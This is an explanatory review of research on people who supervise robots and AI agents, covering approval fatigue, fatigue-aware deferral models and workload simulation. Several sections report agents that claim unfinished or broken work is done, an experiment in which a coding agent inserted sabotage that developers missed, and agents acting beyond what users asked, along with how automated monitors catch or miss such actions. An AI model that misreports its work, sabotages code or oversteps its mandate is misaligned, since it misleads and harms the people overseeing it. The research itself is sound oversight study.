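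According to *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, teams with the synthetic pilot performed as well as the novice teams and worse than the teams with an expert, but they volunteered less information. Researchers distinguish pushing information (sending it before anyone asks) from pulling it (asking for it). Effective teams push more than they pull, which in this task is a sign that members anticipate what the others need. If a pilot doesn't report that the drone has reached the right height, for example, the photographer has to remember to ask, send a message and wait. A second study with the same task found that the synthetic teammates responded more slowly to changes and tended to spend longer on each target than all-human teams.

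*Conversation dynamics in a multiplayer video game with knowledge asymmetry* cites research on a three-person reconnaissance task in which teams with an artificial agent communicated more rigidly than all-human teams, which led them to perform worse when they met unexpected obstacles. A designer who looked only at average performance against novices would miss this weakness.

These findings fit the claim that a teammate who doesn't share information creates extra work for the rest of the team. But the experiments compared whole teams, so they can't separate the effect of missing messages from the effects of the model's flying or limited language. The model is also at least a decade old. Current language models write far more fluently, but they may not send the right information at the right time without being asked.

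People's expectations can also affect a team. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* (Josten, 2026) describes an experiment in which people believed a human teammate was an AI. They rated the team's shared thinking lower, even though their understanding of the task matched their teammate's about as well as in other teams. People could therefore distrust a machine somewhat before it has made a mistake.

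### Handing over what the team knows

Josten's review covers 51 publications on how teams share knowledge when they supervise ships remotely or do similar work. In research Josten cites, the rate of successful information handoffs, in which one teammate passes important information to another, was strongly correlated with situation awareness and mission success. Josten does not treat the amount of talk as evidence of shared understanding, since a message has to be relevant to the task and the recipient has to use it.

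The review concerns people who work at the same time, but its ideas suggest why a shift change is risky. The relief operator in the van can read in the log that robot three stopped at 03:40, but the log may not record that his colleague saw a doubtful shape behind the slab and meant to go back to it. Teams also rely on knowing who knows what, so when the colleague leaves, the others lose both her knowledge and the person they would have asked.

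A mistaken belief can also persist through a handover. In 2018 the Norwegian frigate *Helge Ingstad* collided with the tanker *Sola TS*. Norwegian accident investigators found that the officers on the bridge had changed watch shortly before. They had noticed the tanker as a brightly lit object near the shore but had not established what it was, and the new officer of the watch took it to be stationary. Josten suggests, as an assumption, that the bridge team kept looking for information that confirmed its first impression.

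The frigate had its crew on board, and much of the evidence in Josten's review also comes from outside remote ship operation.

| Claim | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| A three-dimensional route briefing makes a ship's intended route clearer to the pilot and the ship's master | A prototype for remote pilotage |
| Teams do worse when members lose the contact that comes from sharing a room | Submarines and remote operations centres |
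| Seating a crew in an inward-facing circle reduces talk and helps them complete more tasks | A simulated submarine control room |
| A shared display that people can point at and mark improves shared situation awareness | Nuclear power plants |
| Distant staff can miss physical conditions, such as a train having stopped on a slope | Railways |

Only the first claim comes directly from remote work with ships, though the second partly does. The others are reasonable ideas to try, but a submarine crew in one room has different problems from an operator ashore whose colleague is on a ship. Josten also selected and coded the publications alone, discussing only doubtful cases with others. He calls for studies that compare traditional bridge crews with remote operators, which could show how much a team loses when nobody in the control room can feel the ship move. He also calls for tests of team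 debriefings and cross-training in maritime teams that include autonomous systems.

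## What happens to people who supervise AI agents?

Many people now supervise AI agents at work. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task in steps, such as reading files, running commands and writing code. The person sets the task, waits, answers questions, approves risky actions and checks the result. This is supervisory control, as in the van, but the evidence on agents is newer, and much of it comes from companies that sell them.

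### Running several agents at once

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents in parallel. Eight of them typically ran three at once. They started extra agents mainly to fill the time they would have spent waiting for the first one. One developer, with five or six running, was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine or trying to redirect". Developers overlooked agents that had stalled or needed an answer, forgot which window held which task, and struggled to resume tasks after an interruption.

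The waits are awkward because they vary so much. Jack Downey, who builds automation systems with AI, said in CBS News' *Is AI productivity prompting burnout?* that one task might take five seconds, another 50 seconds and another five minutes. "You're constantly waiting… and you're changing gears," he said.

People may not notice how much they switch between windows. *Evolving with AI* (2026) found from logs that developers who used AI returned to their programming window slightly more often each month, while those who didn't use it did so less often. But about as many developers said that AI had reduced their switching as said it had increased it.

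The fan-out formula fits agents fairly well, but the result depends on whether the supervisor checks their work. Suppose an agent works alone for ten minutes, and its supervisor then needs two minutes to read its summary and set the next task. Fan-out is 10/2 + 1, or 6. If a proper check takes another eight minutes, fan-out falls to 10/10 + 1, or 2. A supervisor who skips the checks can still run six agents, but won't see errors on the screen. A robot stuck on a slab shows a speed of zero, whereas an agent that has misunderstood its task may produce tidy code and report that it has finished.

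*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 41% often had agents report work as finished when parts were missing or broken, and 39% often got output that was plausible but incorrect. Most (69%) agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents write. A possible reason is that agents produce text six to nine times as fast as an adult reads, according to measurements cited by Long and colleagues.

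Better displays help with some parts of supervising agents. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that helps people plan tasks and shows which agents need attention. Sixteen developers had 20 minutes to complete six small programming jobs, once with the dashboard and once without. They finished an average of 5.7 jobs with it and 4.2 without it, and the peak number of agents they ran at once averaged 3.3 with it and 2.3 without it. Their sense of control and of how successfully they redirected the agents did not improve significantly. The developers didn't have to review the code, so the extra agents may have produced more work than they could have checked.

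### Wrong answers that look right

Security analysts' work is a good setting for testing what happens when an agent is wrong, because researchers can plant mistakes among real cases. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 professional analysts each classify 25 suspicious emails as malicious or harmless. Some worked without an agent, while others saw a Microsoft agent's verdict and reasons for each email. The agent had judged all the emails correctly, so Bono changed some of its verdicts and gave plausible but false reasons for them.

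| | Analysts without the agent | Analysts who saw its verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a threat the agent wrongly called harmless | 17% | 46% |
| Raised a false alarm on an email the agent rightly called harmless | 35% | 14% |
| Raised a false alarm on an email the agent wrongly called malicious | 48% | 54% |

The difference in the last row was not statistically significant. Bono concludes that analysts did not simply accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts, and they spent more time on malicious emails than analysts without the agent did. "Harmless" verdicts had more influence, making analysts more willing to pass an email whether or not it was dangerous, so false alarms fell and misses rose. Relying on these verdicts was partly reasonable, because Bono had told the analysts that "harmless" verdicts were right 95% of the time.

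Bono recommends letting the agent close the emails it calls harmless, because analysts add little by reviewing them. But the analysts caught 54% of the threats the agent had wrongly cleared, and nobody would catch those if the agent closed them automatically. Whether this is a good idea depends on how often the agent makes such mistakes and how much harm each one does. Microsoft sells the agent and employs Bono. The queue of 25 emails was also too short to show how analysts behave late in a shift.

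Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage inserted by a coding agent. Even when a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code.

Field studies cover longer periods but rarely have a correct answer to compare with. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in a university's security operations centre, where analysts review alerts about possible intrusions. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts and built an agent that gathered evidence and drafted reports. Other experienced analysts could also use it during the last four months. In more than 90% of cases, analysts reused its output in the report that closed the alert. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time, compared with their own estimates of how long the work took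 by hand.

Banstola and colleagues attribute the high rate of reuse to output that was easy to verify. The agent laid out its evidence as an analyst would, with screenshots of the pages it had consulted. This format makes checking easier, but it also makes a wrong report look familiar and complete. The reuse rate alone doesn't show whether analysts checked the evidence. The agent could only read the centre's systems, so it couldn't damage them, but an analyst could still close the case on a real intrusion because of a mistaken report.

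### Approving one action after another

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. When people are repeatedly asked to approve a machine's actions and begin to check them less carefully, this is called approval fatigue, though tiredness may not be the cause. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation.

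Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), an announcement about the company's coding agent, reports the largest experiment on this question. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about. Approving the request did not run the command.

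Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. An automated check, in which a language model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The announcement also gives the number of commands that only one of the two blocked, which is enough to fill in the rest of this table:

| | The check blocked it | The check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
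| The tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers had blocked only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed, so people who review requests this way would add little protection beyond the check.

Testers also did worse as a session went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed the same.

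In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. This contrast suggests that people still read and question some of what the agent shows them. Most permission requests are harmless, and a perfectly careful person might approve more than 97% of them, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. A rejected plan doesn't necessarily mean that someone spotted a danger, because people also reject plans that they find clumsy or that don't match what they wanted.

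Readers have several reasons to be cautious about the experiment. Anthropic was defending a product change, since its announcement replaced manual approval with the automated check as the default. The testers may have been less careful than they would be at work because they had no code of their own to lose, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. The announcement also gives no false-alarm rate for the planted-command test, on which a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

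Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that auto mode's check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' real work. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves.

With more than 1,000 testers, the 13.6% figure has a margin of error of only about two percentage points, so it is good evidence that people in these conditions miss most dangerous commands. The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain because Anthropic does not say how many testers saw the command early and how many late.

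Developers' own accounts support this. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action, such as connecting to an outside service, without looking closely. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who did not (70% versus 43%). These are self-reports from volunteers, but it seems unlikely that many would exaggerate their carelessness.

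### Tiredness, habit, rarity or different people?

Fatigue is the first of four possible explanations for the fall from 17% to 5%. People often become worse at detection within half an hour of watching. But Anthropic reports the number of requests, not the time spent working, and fifty requests could take ten minutes or two hours.

Habit could produce the same decline in someone who is wide awake. After pressing the same key for dozens of similar requests, a person may press it before reading the next one. Practitioners quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests. Some skipped the review when short of time.

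Rarity may explain why the rate was low even at the start, because people miss rare targets from the first minute. It could also contribute to the decline, because testers may read less closely as they come to expect fewer dangerous requests. If a tester starts with no idea how common dangerous requests are and then sees *n* harmless ones, a standard rule of probability puts the chance that the next one is dangerous at 1/(*n* + 2), which is 8% after ten requests and 2% after 50.

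Finally, the testers who saw the dangerous command late may have been less careful from the start. Each tester saw only one such command, and only those who received more than 50 requests could see it after the fiftieth. Someone who approves everything quickly may get through more requests. For example, careful testers might block 20% of dangerous commands and hasty ones 4%, however many requests they have already seen. If four in five of the early group and one in 16 of the late group were careful, the share blocked would fall from about 17% to 5%. The mix would have to differ a great deal to explain the whole decline, but a smaller difference could explain part of it.

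An experiment could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time:

| Explanation | Change to the experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Some testers rest just before the dangerous command | They block it more often |
| Habit | The request suddenly looks different or needs a different key | Testers block it more often without having rested |
| Rarity | Some testers see several dangerous commands early on | They block more of the later ones |
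| Different people | Everyone gets the same number of requests, with the dangerous one at a random point | The decline shrinks or disappears |

A rest could also break a habit, so some testers should get both the rest and the altered request. The experiment should include unusual but harmless commands to measure false alarms. It should also ask testers afterwards to judge the dangerous command with no time limit, because some may not have understood it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval requests show a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains. Poor understanding could explain why testers blocked so few commands overall, but not the decline, since they presumably understood commands as well after 50 requests as before.

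*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of comparing different people by following the same 400 as they repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. From the first tenth of reviews to the last, comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything.

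A single tiring session can't explain a change over months, so the remaining explanations are habit, a growing backlog or justified trust. The typical time between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which is consistent with a backlog. Yu and colleagues favour habit because reviewers commented less as they approved more. But better code also needs fewer comments, and the study did not measure code quality, so the agents may have improved.

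An experiment with ordinary users gives some support to the idea that people miss unwanted actions because they are rare. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. This may be because unwanted actions were common in Yan's study, but the requests were also in plain language and the session took only about 11 minutes. Some approvals were not really mistakes. Most people (88%) let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling.

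The same experiment suggests that fewer requests do not always lead to closer scrutiny. Another group set rules in advance for what the assistant could do, what it could never do and when it had to ask. They received 10.9 approval requests on average instead of 18. Yet when the assistant asked to do something they had not requested, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that decided on each action individually. The comparison is not entirely fair, because people who strongly objected to a type of action could forbid it and never see a request for it. But if the number of requests were the main problem, the group with fewer should have done better.

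### Feeling worn out

Approval fatigue may have little to do with tiredness, but some people who supervise AI say the work exhausts them. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues' *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026), published in the *Harvard Business Review* in March, reports a survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies. The Boston Consulting Group ran the survey with researchers from the University of California, Riverside. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced this kind of mental fatigue at some point.

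Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why* gives a fuller account of the results. Workers whose roles required sustained monitoring of AI reported more mental effort, fatigue and information overload. Using a few AI tools was associated with higher productivity, but the gains shrank as people used more tools at once. Those who had experienced "brain fry" reported more mistakes, including serious ones, and were more likely to want to leave their jobs. But workers who used AI to spend less time on routine, repetitive tasks reported lower burnout. After a long session with AI, one finance director could no longer tell whether the output made sense, so they stopped work until the next day.

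A survey at a single point in time can't show that AI caused the exhaustion, because people may use more tools when they already have too much work. The researchers defined "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI beyond one's capacity, so anyone who said yes was already blaming AI. The errors were self-reported, and a person who feels exhausted may remember more of them. The 14% counts people who have ever had the experience, not those who have it on a typical day, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how many workers have ever felt the same way after a day of meetings or email. The Boston Consulting Group advises companies on how to use AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

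Later surveys used different questions but support parts of this picture. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and half reported both. The most demanding activity was understanding and reviewing code they had not written. Agents can therefore reduce the total work while making what remains harder. One developer said the shift from writing code to reviewing it "changes how engineering fatigue feels over a long work week". In *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), a preliminary study of software professionals, many participants described extra work assessing and completing AI output. Others reported no difficult experiences, and one said AI had made the job much easier.

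The experiments by Anthropic, Bono, Long and Yan did not compare rested people with tired ones, so they don't establish how well a tired person supervises agents. Conditions may matter as much as hours worked. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, describe a submarine technician who must review an AI system's security alerts while tracking nearby ships. The technician is busiest in shallow, crowded waters, where an intrusion could do the most damage. They propose estimating the technician's spare capacity from readings such as depth, nearby traffic and recent manoeuvres, and holding back minor alerts when that capacity is low. This would avoid sensors on the body, but they have not yet tested whether those readings predict how well people review alerts.

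## How can a model of an organisation represent people who tire?

The software at the collapsed building could judge most of the images itself and pass only some of them to the operator. To plan this, the site commander needs to know how often the operator will be right. A single accuracy figure from a test at two in the afternoon would be wrong for much of the night, yet models of human–AI organisations often use such a figure. Newer models replace it with a fatigue curve, a record of recent answers or a simulated person, but researchers have rarely compared these with people at work.

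### A person who never changes

Learning to defer means training a system to decide which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a person. Older systems passed on a case whenever their own confidence was low, even if the person would do no better. In learning to defer, the system also estimates the person's chance of being right, and passes the case on if that chance is at least as high as its own. For example, if the software gives a 75% probability that a shape is rubble, it should pass the shape to the operator if she judges 85% of such shapes correctly, but keep it if she judges only 70% correctly.

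The rule depends on both estimates being accurate. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) criticise most existing methods for treating the human expert's accuracy as constant. Such a method would pass the operator the same shapes in the first hour of her shift and in the fifteenth.

### A curve for warming up and wearing out

In FALCON, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, a person's accuracy depends on how many cases they have handled in the session. It rises as they settle into the task and later falls. After *n* cases, accuracy is

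*s* + (*p* − *s*)(*n*/*a*)² while *n* is no more than *a*, and

*f* + (*p* − *f*) / (1 + e^(*k*(*n* − *b*))) after that.

Here *s* is the accuracy at the start, *p* the peak and *f* the floor. Accuracy peaks after *a* cases, *b* is the midpoint of the decline, and *k* sets how steep it is. For a session of 100 cases, the first example in the paper has *s* = 0.9, *p* = 1, *f* = 0.7, *a* = 5, *b* = 37.5 and *k* = 0.1, which gives:

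| Cases handled | 0 | 5 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 44 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 100% | 96% | 90% | 83% | 80% | 73% | 70% |

The count goes up by one when the person takes a case and stays the same when the AI takes it.

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time. On average, the person does better than the AI until she has handled about 44 cases. If she takes all 100, she gets about 81 right, hardly more than the AI's 80. If she takes 44 and the AI takes 56, together they get about 85 right.

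The choice is harder when the AI is more accurate on some cases than on others. Suppose it is right on 95% of 50 easy cases and 65% of 50 hard ones, while the person, as in FALCON, is equally accurate on both. If she takes only the hard cases, the team gets about 93 right. If she also takes ten easy cases early on, while her accuracy is above 95%, the total falls to about 91. She is more likely than the AI to get each of those ten right, but they leave her more tired for the later hard cases. A rule that only compares the two accuracies at that moment would still assign her the easy cases.

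Zhang and colleagues therefore use a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process models a series of choices, each of which brings a reward and affects the state in which the next is made. In FALCON, the state is the current case and the person's count, the choice is who takes the case, and the reward is a correct answer from either the person or the AI. The constraints are lower and upper limits on the person's workload. For example, Zhang and colleagues set them at 55% and 65% of cases to have the AI handle about 40%. During training, one penalty grows while the person's share is too high, and another grows while it is too low. The limits apply to the average over many sessions, so the person can still get too many cases in a single session.

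### How well FALCON did

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods on four sets of images. Each session had 100 images, or 200 for the set of everyday objects. The scores below are roughly the average accuracy as the AI's share of cases goes from none to all.

| Images | Best earlier method | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 71.0 | 74.0 |
| Colon tissue | 83.2 | 84.1 |
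| Photographs that convey emotions | 63.3 | 64.4 |
| Microscope images of collagen | 84.6 | 86.1 |

FALCON's lead over earlier methods grew as people tired faster. In a further test with the everyday objects, each method was trained and tested on the same fatigue curve. FALCON beat the best earlier method by 0.8 points when people stayed accurate, 3.8 points with normal fatigue and 5.0 points with rapid fatigue. When people stayed accurate, dividing the cases between person and AI was no better than leaving them all to one of the two.

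All the people in these tests were simulated. The section headed "Real-world Human Studies" uses a published curve from 1997, in which radiologists' correct recall rate for mammograms fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON did best with that curve too, but the expert was still simulated. The simulated people made mistakes at random, regardless of how hard the image was. The benchmark is good evidence that a system can exploit fatigue if people tire roughly as the curves assume, but it provides no evidence that people do tire that way.

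### Learning from recent answers

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a system that learns from training data how a person's accuracy usually changes over a session, without assuming a curve of any particular shape. During the session, the system also receives feedback on whether the person's last answer was right, but only for cases it has passed on, because the person doesn't answer the others.

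In one test, simulated experts followed the accuracy curves of three real people who had labelled everyday images. The table shows how often the person and the AI together were right, averaged over 50 images.

| | Method that ignores time | Usual pattern only | Usual pattern and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 90.4% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Second person | 91.5% | 93.6% | 93.7% |
| Third person | 93.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

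Nearly all the gain came from knowing the usual pattern. Feedback helped more when the simulated expert departed from that pattern, but it added at most about 0.6 points, even when accuracy unexpectedly dropped by 15 points.

Mou and colleagues also replayed 200 real answers from each of the three people. The gains over the method that ignores time were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest could be due to chance. Using real answers makes this a stronger test, since people's mistakes depend on which images they find difficult. But these people had labelled the images without an AI sharing the work, so a replay can't show how their accuracy would have changed if an AI had labelled half the images.

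The two systems make different assumptions about what tires people. In FALCON, people tire from handling cases, so giving someone fewer cases now keeps them accurate for later. The experts that Mou and colleagues simulated get worse as the session goes on, however few cases they receive, so giving them fewer cases early on doesn't help. An organisation should hold some cases back from a fresh person if the first assumption is true, and give them as many as possible if the second is.

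Measured declines often fit both assumptions. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. The radiologists could have been tired from the cases they had read or from the hours that had passed. Both assumptions are partly true for the operator in the van, because difficult images tire her and so does time awake, which grows even when the software passes her nothing.

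### Several people with limited time

An organisation usually has several reviewers, each with time for a limited number of cases. Suppose two analysts can each take one more. The senior analyst would get case A right 95% of the time and case B 90%, while the junior would get A right 90% of the time and B 60%. If the senior takes A because she is better at it, the junior has to take B, and they can expect 1.55 correct answers between them. If they swap, they can expect 1.80.

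Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, avoid this problem by assigning a whole batch of cases at once. Their system, DeCCaF, estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each case. A solver then searches for the best overall assignment that keeps every analyst within their limit. The estimates also account for differences in the cost of mistakes, such as when accepting a fraudulent application costs a bank more than rejecting an honest one.

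In tests with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts and an AI, DeCCaF reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average. It did better than an earlier deferral method in five of six settings, with no clear winner in the sixth. But in the model, each analyst is as accurate on the last case of the day as on the first, and takes no more cases after reaching a fixed limit. The model can divide work within these limits, but someone else has to determine what they should be.

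### Why sending everything can let more errors through

Real reviewers can keep working past a sensible limit, but less reliably. Suppose an AI makes 100 decisions a day, 20 of which are wrong, and can rank the decisions by how doubtful they are. The 20 most doubtful decisions contain ten of the errors, and the next four groups of 20 contain five, three, one and one.

A reviewer catches 90% of the errors in the first 20 decisions she checks. From the 21st on, her catch rate drops by one percentage point with each decision until it reaches 20%. The decisions reach her in random order during the day.

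| Decisions sent to her | Errors she never sees | Errors she sees but misses | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 20 most doubtful | 10 | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| 40 | 5 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| 60 | 2 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| 80 | 1 | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| All 100 | 0 | 8.4 | 8.4 |

The number of errors she catches is the number of errors in her pile multiplied by her average reliability. Sending her more decisions helps only if it raises the number of errors in her pile by a larger percentage than it lowers her reliability. Going from 60 decisions to 80 raises the errors in her pile from 18 to 19, or 6%, but lowers her average reliability from 76% to 67%, or 12%, so she catches fewer errors.

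This result depends on the AI's ability to rank its decisions by how doubtful they are. If it couldn't tell which were doubtful, sending her everything would be best, because each extra decision would be as likely as any other to be wrong and she would still catch some of the errors. The order in which she checks them matters too. If the decisions can wait until she has the whole pile, she can start with the most doubtful, check all 100 and let only 4.6 errors through, fewer than in any row of the table. But an AI agent that needs permission to continue usually can't wait for the whole pile to build up.

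Adding staff can also change which approach lets fewer errors through. When two such reviewers split the work, 3.9 errors get through if they check everything, compared with 4.1 if they check only the 60 most doubtful decisions.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, found a similar pattern by simulating a person reviewing 125 actions by a coding agent, 83 of which Turan judged to need approval or blocking. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, called its capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 50, 39% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw everything, but only 22% did when an automated check passed on just the riskiest 72% of actions. With a capacity of ten, 69% got through when the reviewer saw everything and 56% when the check passed on the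 riskiest 64%, which was the best share at that capacity.

Turan acknowledges that the pattern follows from the assumed decline in reliability. Assuming that a fresh reviewer is perfect is also optimistic, since the testers who reviewed Claude Code's requests approved most dangerous commands even early in a session. The simulation supports a warning that more review can be worse, but an organisation can't use it to work out how much review is too much in its own case.

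### Simulating the workplace

All these models treat work as a series of separate cases, but a real reviewer also answers the phone, covers for colleagues and asks for second opinions. Brahms, a simulation tool that NASA researchers use, can represent this part of the job. Modellers give simulated people activities, beliefs and locations, and a day's events arise from how these interact. In *Multiagent Work Practice Simulation*, Clancey and Sierhuis say that a model should include practices such as informal help, impromptu meetings and workarounds.

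*Work Practice Simulation of Complex Human-Automation Systems in Safety Critical Situations* (Clancey, Linde and colleagues, 2013) describes a Brahms model based on the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany. That night one controller was working at two stations while his colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled the main telephone line and part of his warning system. His instruction to one crew to descend conflicted with their collision-avoidance system's instruction to climb. The model generalises the roles, systems and events involved, so the accident is one of many possible configurations.

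Reproducing the accident checks whether the model gets the sequence of events right. But many different models could reproduce the events of one night, and a match doesn't show how often a controller in that position would make the same decision. Records of ordinary days could provide a broader check. *Agent Based Modeling of Collaboration and Work Practices*, which describes a Brahms model of a day aboard the International Space Station, mentions recurring discrepancies in the ship's logs. Brahms can include a tired controller, but the modeller has to decide how tiredness changes the controller's behaviour.

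In Work Models that Compute, from Amy Pritchett's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, the modeller first lists the actions a flight requires, the information each one needs and when it is due, then assigns each action to a pilot or to the automation. Simulating the same flight with different assignments shows when too many actions fall to one pilot and how much information the pilots and the automation have to exchange. The modeller can also limit how many actions a pilot handles at once, which delays the rest.

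Like the queueing simulations of robot operators, this counts demands on a person's time. It needs data from real crews to show how many actions are too many, and whether that number is lower at four in the morning. Gore and Corker (2001) recommend using models of human performance early in a design, together with simulations with real people. That seems the best use of workplace simulations in general, since they can find a bad combination of events that nobody thought to test, and trials with people can then show whether it is a problem.

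### Simulating the person

A cognitive architecture is a program that imitates the steps of human thought. ACT-R, one of the best known, selects a small mental step about every 50 milliseconds. Glenn Gunzelmann and colleagues added fatigue to ACT-R by making it more likely to select no step and do nothing for that moment.

A small calculation shows how this can turn gradual tiredness into sudden lapses. A half-second lapse takes ten empty moments in a row. If each moment has a 50% chance of being empty, the chance of ten in a row is 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%. At 80% it is 11%, and at 90% it is 35%. (In the actual model, each empty moment also makes the next one more likely.)

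Gunzelmann and colleagues compared the model with psychomotor vigilance test results from people who had stayed awake for 88 hours, and it reproduced their slower responses and their lapses. Of the approaches compared here, this one has the most direct link to measured sleep loss. But the test requires no judgement, so the match is only weak evidence that the model could predict how people would assess a doubtful shape or an agent's plan.

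Human reliability analysis estimates the probability of an error on a given task without modelling the mental steps involved. In SPAR-H, a method developed for the US nuclear regulator, the analyst starts from a standard error rate, such as 1 in 100 for diagnosing a problem, and multiplies it by a factor for each unfavourable condition. Degraded fitness for duty, which covers fatigue, multiplies the rate by five, and high stress multiplies it by two. A tired operator under high stress therefore has an estimated 10% chance of error in diagnosing a problem (0.01 × 5 × 2).

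The method is simple enough to apply to a whole plant, but coarse. A slightly tired operator and one who has been awake for 22 hours may get the same multiplier, and multiplying assumes that fatigue has the same proportional effect at every level of stress. Researchers compared the predictions of several such methods with the performance of licensed crews in a Norwegian reactor simulator. The predictions varied between methods and between teams of analysts using the same method.

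### Forecasting workload with simulated users

Language models offer a cheaper way to simulate people. In *Synthetic TLX*, Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) had AI agents forecast how people would rate a task's workload on NASA-TLX. They compared the forecasts with ratings from 162 people, each of whom did one of three tasks: writing emails, shopping on a website or solving a mystery with a chatbot. Each person did a basic version of the task, a more complex version and a version with a needless burden, such as important details buried in a wall of text.

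The forecasts were most accurate when the agent played the role of a human user and carried out the task before rating it. The table shows that method's average across the six scales, from 0 to 100.

| Task | Rated by | Basic | More complex | Needless burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | People | 48 | 53 | 51 |
| | Simulated users | 10 | 15 | 19 |
| Website | People | 20 | 26 | 33 |
| | Simulated users | 20 | 31 | 25 |
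| Chatbot | People | 46 | 57 | 52 |
| | Simulated users | 17 | 23 | 22 |

Like people, the simulated users rated both modified versions as harder than the basic one. But in the email and website tasks, they ranked the two modified versions in the opposite order from people, although the difference in people's email ratings was small enough to be due to chance. They also greatly underestimated the workload of the emails and the chatbot. Kuo and colleagues reduced such gaps by rescaling the forecasts, but they tested the results on the same ratings they had used for the rescaling.

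The highest correlation between forecasts and ratings was 0.83, in the chatbot task. This figure covers all six scales together, so some of it may come from easy predictions, such as low physical demand when sitting at a computer. A designer could reasonably use the method to find obvious problems before testing with people. It has not been shown to predict fatigue, because it forecasts the workload of single tasks and doesn't represent the effect of a fiftieth email or a night without sleep.

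### Monitoring, breaks and sleep

Of the models here, FALCON connects fatigue most directly with the division of work, but it makes the simplifying assumption that cases handled by the AI do not add to a person's fatigue. This is plausible if she can ignore those cases or leave the room, but doubtful if she has to watch the AI work, since long monitoring causes passive fatigue.

The model can represent this if each case that the AI handles adds a quarter of a case to the person's count. If she and the AI take alternate cases, each pair adds 1.25. With the example curve and an AI that is right 80% of the time, her advantage then ends after about 35 cases of her own instead of 44. The order of the cases also begins to matter, because she tires during long waits between her own. The quarter is an invented figure, and nobody has measured it for this kind of work.

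FALCON also doesn't model recovery within a session. Suppose the person takes a break after 40 cases and it halves her count to 20. She would get about 18 of her next 20 cases right, instead of about 15 without the break. A system that still counted from 40 would pass her too few cases when she was most useful. Tracking her answers doesn't fully solve this because, as Mou and colleagues point out, a system that rarely passes her cases can't detect that she has recovered. They suggest passing her an occasional case to check whether she has.

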